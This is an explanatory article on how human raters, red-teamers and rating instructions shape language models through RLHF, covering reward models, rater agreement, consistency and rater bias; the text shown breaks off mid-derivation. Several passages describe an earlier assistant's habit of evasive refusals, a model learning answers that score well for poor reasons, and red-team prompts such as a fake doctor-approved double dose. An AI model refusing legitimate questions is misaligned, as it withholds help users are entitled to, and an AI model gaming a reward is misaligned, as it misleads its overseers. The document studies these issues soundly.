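# How human raters and red-teamers influence AI outputs, and what to disclose about their prompts and feedback

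## How people's judgments and prompts enter a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages, and in the later stages people shape what it says. Some people write sample answers, while raters compare the model's answers and choose the better one. Red-teamers write prompts (the messages that a model responds to) meant to make it behave badly. Much of this work reaches the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with ChatGPT.

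In a hypothetical case, a user asks a health assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day. The model produces two candidate answers. Answer A says that most adults can, gives the daily limit for each drug and names the people who should avoid ibuprofen. Answer B says that the assistant cannot give medical advice and suggests a doctor. A rater picks A. Months later, another user asks about ibuprofen and a hay fever tablet, a question no rater saw. The model, now trained on judgments like that one, answers directly with limits and warnings, where the older model would have declined.

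### From raw text to example answers

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection drawn largely from the web. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. A base model given the ibuprofen question might well produce a page of other people's medication questions.

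People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The classic example is InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and trained the model on their answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and others from the contractors.

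Other models now supply much of this material. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them machine-written. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that developers now spend much of their remaining budget for human writing on new prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### Preference comparisons

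A preference comparison is a record of one prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they asked raters to rank four to nine answers at once, so each ranking produced between six and 36 comparisons.

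Besides ranking answers, raters can give numerical scores, written comments or direct corrections to the text, according to *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues. A comment on answer A such as "state the limits per day, not per dose" gives much more information than a tick beside A. Rankings are easier to collect than scores and easier to train on than comments, and they became the most common form of feedback.

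Reducing a rater's judgment to a choice between two answers loses detail. In its early work, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, then reduced each mark to A or B before training. Training therefore treated a slight preference for A the same as a judgment that B was useless. The choice is also only relative, so if both answers give the wrong dose of a medicine, the rater still picks one and training treats it as the better answer.

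Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused controversial questions, as answer B does, and could then stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced the habit to their raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For later tests, they changed the rating instructions, the written guidance on what counts as a good answer. When two replies were equally harmless, raters were to prefer the one that explained its objection. The same pair of answers can therefore produce opposite records under different instructions.

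### The reward model

Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, the reward, which is higher for answers that raters would be more likely to choose.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strengths are written as powers of *e*, with the rewards as exponents, the formula becomes

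$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose 100 raters see the two ibuprofen answers and 60 choose A. The difference in reward that matches this split is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.41$$

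If raters split evenly between two answers, the difference between the answers' rewards would be 0, and if 90 out of 100 votes went to one answer, it would be about 2.20. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 0.41 and 0 describe the raters exactly as well as rewards of 5.41 and 5. A single reward therefore means nothing until someone sets a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scale until the contractors' example answers had an average reward of zero.

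Training finds these rewards by minimising the average penalty for bad predictions. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If A and B have equal rewards, the penalty is 0.69 for every vote. If A's reward is 0.41 higher, the penalty is 0.51 for each of the 60 votes for A and 0.92 for each of the 40 votes for B. The average is then 0.67, the lowest that any gap gives.

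Using a hundred votes on one pair simplifies the arithmetic, but a real reward model is mostly trained on a few judgments for each of many thousands of prompts and has to generalise from them. The InstructGPT reward models did this about as well as the raters' consistency allowed. In a test that left out one group of raters at a time, the models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

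The number does not show why the raters disagreed. The 40 people who chose B may have been careless, or they may have included every nurse in the group. Fernandes and colleagues note more generally that people give contradictory feedback on the same output, and that a single feedback function may not capture these contradictions.

### Training against the reward

RLHF then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels at this stage. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model's answers drifted from those it gave before this stage. They did this because a reward model only approximates human judgments, and a language model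 trained hard enough against one will learn to give answers that score well for poor reasons.

This is how the vote on ibuprofen affects the model's answer about hay fever tablets. The reward model learned to score direct, careful answers above refusals, and training adjusted the language model's weights to favor such answers. However, training for a higher score can turn a 60–40 preference into a much more consistent pattern.

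Example answers and ratings together had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of its untuned predecessor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it reflects human values in general.

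Training methods have grown more complicated since 2022. Some developers train directly on the comparisons and skip the separate reward model. Others add long stages in which software checks the answers to mathematics problems, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training whose full details their developers have not released. People still rate outputs, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the work the company hires people to do through data companies.

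### Where red-teamers come in

A red-teamer usually tests a model that has already learned to answer questions. For example, they might tell the health assistant that a doctor has approved double the maximum dose and ask it to confirm that this is fine. If the model agrees, the developer has found a fault, but the prompt has not yet changed the model.

The developer can then keep the prompt and train on it. Bai and colleagues took 42,496 prompts that people had written in red-team exercises and had a model write 140,335 more from a few examples. A model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, and the team trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In one example, the prompt was a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app, but in the rewrite it declined and explained that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.

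Red-teamers influence a model even when nobody records their opinion of its answers, because their prompts determine which situations the training covers. A threat that none of them thought of may be missing from the training data. A prompt used in training also becomes a poor test, since a good answer may show only that the model was trained on it. For this reason, Bai and colleagues kept 64 red-team prompts out of training and used them to measure harmfulness.

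The same person can write the prompts and judge the replies. In Anthropic's early harmlessness work, a worker wrote a message meant to provoke a harmful reply, then chose between the model's two replies.

### When a model does the rating

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a comparison by a human rater costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment by a strong model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore let a model do part of the rating, and people write the instructions it follows.

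Bai and colleagues wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, their software picked a principle at random and showed it to a model with a prompt and two answers, (A) and (B), and the model had to choose between them. Under one principle, the model had to pick the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a single reward model.

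This arrangement makes human influence more concentrated. The 16 principles were drawn at random, so each governed about 11,400 comparisons on average, far more than most raters could get through. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. When some of their trained models turned preachy, they reworded principles to discourage accusatory replies. The answers seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples rather than measuring it.

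A more recent technique scores each answer against a rubric, a checklist specific to that prompt. A model often writes the rubric, following instructions written by a person. One template that Lambert reproduces requires between seven and twenty criteria and specifies how to phrase each one.

### Three kinds of influence, and their records

The influence of a rating, an instruction or a prompt here means the difference it makes to a model's outputs. Ratings, example answers, rating instructions and reused red-team prompts affect the model's weights, so their influence lasts until someone retrains the model and can reach every user.

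A prompt affects one output or one conversation without changing the model's weights, but the effect can still be large. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening passage that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions better. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best passage they found. Companies do something similar with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app than with no system prompt.

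People also influence the *public record* when they choose what to report. Their choice affects what outsiders believe about the model but doesn't change the model itself. If a red-teamer sends the double-dose message 200 times, gets three bad answers and publishes one without giving the counts, readers can't tell whether such answers are rare or constant. By then, the message may have had an influence in all three ways, by prompting the published answer, by being used in the developer's training, and by affecting the assistant's reputation through publication.

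| Influence on | Records it leaves |
|---|---|
| The weights | Training prompts and their origin; example answers; preference comparisons, with rater, date and strength of preference; rating instructions, including principles and rubrics; the reward model and training settings |
| One output | The whole conversation, including the system prompt; the model version and its settings; the number of attempts |
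| The public record | The log of all attempts and how a judge marked each; the red-team instructions; the rule for choosing what to publish; the published selection |

Outsiders see little of the data in the top row. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as one type of text in the training material. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. The comparisons would not explain much by themselves, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarise their joint effect. This was one of their reasons for putting the aims of training into a short, readable list.

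## Choosing raters, instructing them and checking their judgments

Of the hundred raters in the ibuprofen example, 60 preferred the direct answer and 40 the refusal. How the developer should treat the 40 depends on why it asked. If it wanted raters to apply its own policy on medical questions, the 40 made a mistake. If it wanted to know whether the doses were right, a pharmacist's vote should count for more than a student's. If it asked because the public should have a say in how cautious a health assistant is, the 40 hold a legitimate minority view, and the developer shouldn't correct them.

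### What raters are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The designers may overrule any rating they disagree with, because the ratings are meant to reproduce their own judgment. In the evidence role, raters know facts or community views that the designers don't, so the designers would be irrational to ignore them. In the authority role, ratings count because of who gave them. Coyne compares these raters to a "mini-legislature", a random and representative group whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even where no correct answer exists.

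The role affects nearly every practical choice, as this summary of Coyne's account shows.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | How to check the ratings | How to settle a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers, or with each other | Take the majority and treat the rest as error |
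| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

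The case for majority voting on facts rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups of independent voters. If each rater is right about a maximum dose 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time. Adding raters therefore helps only once the developer has found people who know the subject. The raters also have to make their mistakes independently, and several of the problems below violate that condition.

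When ratings are meant to capture community views, developers need to combine them differently, because a majority vote hides disagreement. If 40% of people find a joke offensive, recording only "not offensive" loses that information.

Coyne argues that developers can't mix the roles freely. A company that recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its staff still pays for a panel, but the panel is no longer representative. Coyne also warns that a developer that claims to defer to experts or the public, while its own staff write the answer key, appears to share the blame for harmful outputs even though it has kept control.

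Coyne argues that paid contractors could hold real authority over the company that hired them. Governments create independent agencies to supervise them, and a company could likewise set up a rating process and then stay at arm's length from it. This is possible in principle, but Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly consent to it. His main examples are research methods such as jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. In jury learning, the person building a classifier still chooses which groups of raters decide its output, and in what proportion.

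Coyne recommends handling different kinds of questions differently. He would let the developer decide whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, since the product is the developer's and no fact is at stake. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about a fact, while deciding whether to reproduce offensive words from a song requires evidence about community standards. Whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer is partly a factual question, but he assigns it to authority because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

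Separate ratings for each question cost more, and someone must still decide how much each should count when they conflict. Coyne doesn't solve this problem, but he points out that a single overall rating involves the same weighting and doesn't record it. The ibuprofen raters, for example, had to weigh accuracy against caution, and the record of their choice doesn't show how any of them did it.

### The InstructGPT raters

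The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT in 2022 are an example of extension. In a passage that Coyne quotes, Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the rating instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers also chose raters whose judgments already resembled their own. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. By Coyne's account, the researchers applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with their own labels and graded the written replies. Candidates also reported how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. Coyne considers this last criterion out of place because it selects for knowledge the researchers might lack,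 while the rest of the screening selects for agreement with them.

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. As with Anthropic's evasive assistant, the same pair of answers could get opposite ratings under the two sets of instructions, so anyone who pools such ratings needs to know which instructions applied to each.

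Even a fixed instruction can leave unclear whose standards raters should apply. Ouyang and colleagues asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", so a rater judging the refusal in the ibuprofen example could apply OpenAI's policy, their own opinion or a guess about public opinion. Coyne suspects that such instructions help to explain the low agreement common in this field. He does not test this experimentally, and lists the effect of instructions on raters as a question for future work.

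Anthropic took another approach the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues), letting workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. The researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few who supplied very poor data. They hoped that a large and varied set of ratings would serve them as well as a smaller, more heavily checked set. Coyne classifies this as evidence, though he notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with workers on the workplace chat service Slack, and so mixed in some of their own judgment.

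### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. The article, published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, draws on leaked documents. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several real prompts, and spoke to a person who works on them.

The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and works through three stages:

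1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Write a summary of what the user seems to want.
3. Rate and critique a set of replies that ChatGPT generated.

In the second stage, the rater must commit to an interpretation of the request before judging any reply. This leaves a record, so if two raters disagree about a reply, a supervisor can check whether they understood the request differently.

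Raters score responses from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of Cox's reporting. In one guide that Cox quotes, an excellent response understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Raters are told to mark down flattery, emojis and what OpenAI calls "AI-speak", and to favour restrained, professional language. Flattery matters to OpenAI partly because several lawsuits allege that its GPT-4o model, which was excessively agreeable, contributed to users' suicides.

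Another rule bars claims of personal experience. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. These examples are useful because a general instruction against sounding human would have left raters to guess whether "I" was acceptable.

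These are mostly rules of style, where Coyne thinks a developer may reasonably impose its own taste. Tom's Hardware reports that raters on the project flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, though other teams may. A calm, professional reply that gives the wrong maximum dose of ibuprofen might therefore earn a high mark. Anyone who trains on these ratings should treat them as judgments about intent and manner, and get evidence about accuracy elsewhere.

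One contractor said that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. Contradictory rules are especially damaging when raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, because they leave raters with no single judgment to extend. But this is one person's complaint, and Cox's reporting doesn't measure how often the rules conflict.

### Personal details in the rating queue

Raters on Project Lily don't see usernames, but some prompts contain sensitive information. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they live. This context can help a rater judge a reply, such as an answer about painkillers to a user who earlier mentioned a stomach ulcer, but it also makes the user easier to identify.

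OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. On its website, it warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references, especially in short texts. OpenAI instructs raters to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns, but by then a rater has read them.

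Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, which suggests they did not expect a person to read it. When Cox asked OpenAI whether it had ever told users explicitly that contractors might review their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its site stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance", IBTimes Australia reports.

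The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Users can turn it off, but conversations from before the change remain eligible. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have opted in.

The default affects the ratings as well as users' privacy. Project Lily draws far more on conversations from consumers, including people who never changed the default, than on those from companies and universities, so its raters may see few of the prompts that hospital staff would write.

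### Raters who use AI, and one who chose bad answers

Eight days after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had removed contractors for using a chatbot to do their work. He had obtained more internal documents and spoken to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs over it. One said it happens "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

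Other contractors check the ratings for signs of AI use. OpenAI's projects forbid these checkers to use detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. The projects also forbid Grammarly and AI translation. The checkers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They are not allowed to tell a suspected rater which signs they noticed, since that would make the next attempt harder to spot.

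This policy risks harming honest raters, and Cox's sources do not measure that harm. A fast worker with a formal style could be mistaken for a chatbot, and a rater who never learns why they are suspected can hardly contest it. Mercor, the firm that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI. It did not say how it confirms this or how often it is wrong.

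When a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the developer records a model's judgment as a human's. Developers who deliberately use models as raters, as Bai and colleagues did with their 16 principles, know which model made each choice and what instructions it followed. They don't have this information when a contractor secretly uses a chatbot. If many contractors consult the same chatbot, their ratings will agree more often, so a check based on agreement could rank them among the best raters.

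A fourth contractor, who has worked on training for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. According to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, they doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

Arithmetic partly supports that doubt. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, and one rater in ten stops being careful. If those raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77%. If they always pick the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A still gets the higher reward in both cases, though the difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21 in the first and to 1.05 in the second.

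But this assumes many votes on the same pair. If a prompt gets only one rating, the saboteur's choice is the only one recorded. The damage would also be greater if careless raters clustered on one kind of task, such as long medical answers that take effort to read. These reports establish that the problem exists, but nobody has published a count of how many ratings at OpenAI or elsewhere come from chatbots or from people who have stopped trying.

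### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers commonly look for bad ratings by comparing raters with one another. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. For comparison, two people guessing between two answers in random order would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the InstructGPT figure,

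$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

The raters thus covered a little under half the distance between guessing and perfect agreement.

The chance level varies with the task. Suppose two raters label single answers as harmful or harmless, and each marks 10% of them as harmful. They would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.44, slightly lower than for the raters who agreed on 73% of comparisons. A developer that reports 90% agreement without the chance level makes its raters sound better than they are. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and graded scales such as Project Lily's.

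None of these statistics shows why raters disagree. A kappa of 0.46 would result if two raters saw the same clear winner in 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 54%. Half of those guesses would match by chance, so the raters would agree on 73% of pairs overall. In that case, the developer should write clearer instructions or drop the pairs that have no clear winner.

The same kappa would also result if nobody guessed. Suppose 84% of raters consistently prefer direct answers and 16% consistently prefer cautious ones. Two raters drawn at random would share a preference about 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$). Clearer instructions would do little here, and a majority vote would overrule the same 16% on every prompt. A developer has to ask the same people more than once to tell these situations apart.

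Ouyang and colleagues screened out many candidates who disagreed with them, so the InstructGPT raters probably agreed with one another more than a random group would. Their 73% agreement rate is a fair measure of how consistently a selected team applied the researchers' standard, but a poor guide to how much the public agrees about good answers.

### Whether a rating reflects a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) base a challenge to RLHF as a whole on repeated questions. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's preferences without checking whether the ratings reflect preferences at all.

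Older research about surveys is relevant to raters' judgments. In 1964, Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers with little relation to each other. They apparently had no opinion and made one up to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

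Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no preference, given because the task demanded one.
- A *constructed preference* is a judgment that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and that might differ tomorrow.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a reply that the rater misread.
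- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may still be weak.

Different kinds of rater judgment call for different responses. One proposal is to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously and improve how the task elicits them, fix the process that produced an artifact, and train on genuine preferences.

The researchers propose four consistency tests to tell the kinds apart. A developer can show a rater the same item at different times, reword an item without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or compare the rater's judgments across several items that involve the same value. Low consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

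None of the four tests would reveal that raters understand a word differently if each applies their own meaning consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive and a third practical. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters and comparing groups statistically. A stage like the written summary in Project Lily might also expose some of these differences, though only those about what the user wanted.

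### The results from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the tests on two datasets. They chose these because most others lack repeated ratings of the same item by the same rater. Kirk and colleagues published the first, PRISM, in 2024 to study how views of language models vary between people and cultures. It contains participants' scores for models' responses, and some participants scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. The second, PluriHarms, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

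Researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, so the inconsistency is not confined to a few bad raters.

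The PluriHarms figure comes from 673 judgments on seven pairs of prompts. By the researchers' own analysis, the prompts in four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are, so a rater could be right to score them 15 points apart. The other three pairs differ only in wording and provide better evidence. In 29% of the 281 judgments on those three pairs, the rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One rater scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

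For PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In one case classed as a non-attitude, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one classed as a constructed preference, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

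These 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also define a non-attitude partly by the lack of anything in the exchange to have a preference about, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition. However the inconsistencies are classified, scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are useless as training data.

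The researchers argue that inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They concede that better statistical models of noise could explain some of it, and that nobody knows how common the problem is in developers' private datasets. Comparing two concrete answers may also be easier than rating one prompt on a 100-point scale, and the researchers accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Their evidence is therefore strongest for ratings of harm and other contested values, and weaker for clear-cut choices such as between a correct dose and an incorrect one.

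### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Dropping the least consistent raters is an obvious remedy, but it can change which prompts are judged harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

These changes tended in one direction, although random noise alone could flip some close votes. The more consistent half of the raters gave average harm scores 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but the results section gives it as the gap between the two groups. If the halves were equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65, which is strong for data of this kind. A developer that filters for consistency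 would therefore also get stricter raters, and probably a model that refuses more.

Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that unstable ratings bias the data towards permissiveness. That is plausible, but some of the raters who would fail a consistency test may have been thinking harder about difficult cases. Someone who gives every prompt 100 passes any such test, whereas someone who weighs each prompt and uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary.

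The researchers also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the difference in raters' consistency. This is some reassurance that, at least in this dataset, a consistency filter would not remove one social group. It also means that a developer can't use a questionnaire about these traits to avoid hiring inconsistent raters. Still, a filter can remove a point of view without changing the demographic mix, and a shift of this size in harm scores suggests that it may.

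Whether it is acceptable to discount raters who contradict themselves depends on what the raters are for. If they supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous, a developer can reasonably do this, provided that it checks the result against experts. But if they represent the public, people who change their minds should still be counted, and a filter that changes nearly one verdict in five also changes who is represented.

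Given the four kinds of rating, a developer could take the less drastic step of filtering *responses* rather than removing raters. It could discard the scores for "Hello", rewrite a task that raters misread, and keep the same raters' judgments on questions they answer consistently. For contested prompts, it could train one reward model with the filter and one without, then compare how the resulting assistants behave. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. Until someone tests this, a developer that filters should record the rule it used and how many verdicts changed.

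Checking raters' consistency needn't cost much, because repeating a small set of items for each rater would catch the worst cases of inconsistency. If a rater judges 500 comparisons and 25 are repeats with the order of the answers swapped, the check adds about 5% to the work and tests consistency across time and answer order at once.

### Strain that raters share

The same rater might also judge differently after a bad week. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use "rater state" for a person's current condition, including mood and attention, as opposed to lasting traits such as age or politics. They propose that stressful or distressing work could shift what raters reward, and that raters under the same conditions could shift in the same way.

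Their argument extends the Bradley-Terry formula by letting each reward depend on the rater's state. The reward model then learns an average over the states in which people made their choices. In a hypothetical case, 60% of rested raters prefer the direct ibuprofen answer, but only 40% do after a day of reading distressing conversations has led them to favour caution. If half the ratings come from each condition, the average is 50%, and the reward model learns no preference between the answers. Collecting ten times as many ratings under the same conditions would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

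Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent raters as $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of raters and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With 100 raters and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about nine. Condorcet's result about majorities assumes independent errors, so a majority vote helps less when errors are correlated. Kappa does not detect this problem, because raters who drift in the same direction still agree.

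Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have shown that a persistent shift of this kind would remain after averaging and could reach the reward model, but not that it occurs. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that much less exists about people who compare answers. Workers who move between the two jobs might be the link, but this too needs evidence.

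The paper proposes an audit, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study on publicly available models. One proposed sign is an intense emotional style in a model's replies, which the authors call "survival level emotional authenticity". They have not yet shown that this style can be measured reliably, and they make no claim about what caused any particular model's behavior. A model might reply in this style for many reasons, including its pretraining text, so the style would not by itself indicate that raters were tired.

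Rating records would allow a more direct test. Public datasets often include the time of each rating, but rarely what the rater had seen before, how long they had worked or when they took a break. A developer that keeps this information could show raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, and again after a day of distressing material. If their choices moved in one direction, the developer would have evidence of the effect and a reason to change the working conditions. If the choices varied in no consistent direction, that would be ordinary inconsistency. If they did not change, the hypothesis would have failed for that group of raters.

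## How ratings change what a model says

If 55 out of 100 raters prefer one style of answer and 45 prefer another, a model trained on their choices may use the majority's style nearly all the time. This can happen even when every rater is rested, careful and consistent, because it follows from the way RLHF turns rewards into probabilities.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

RLHF pushes a model towards high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting from its starting point. For each prompt, the aim is to find the answer probabilities that maximise

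$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if training changes nothing. The developer chooses β (beta), which sets how heavily training penalizes drift. A low β lets the model drift far from the original for a small gain in reward.

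Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. If the old model gave A with probability $q$ and the new one gives it with probability $p$, the quantity to maximise is

$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

At the maximum, the slope with respect to $p$ is zero, which gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

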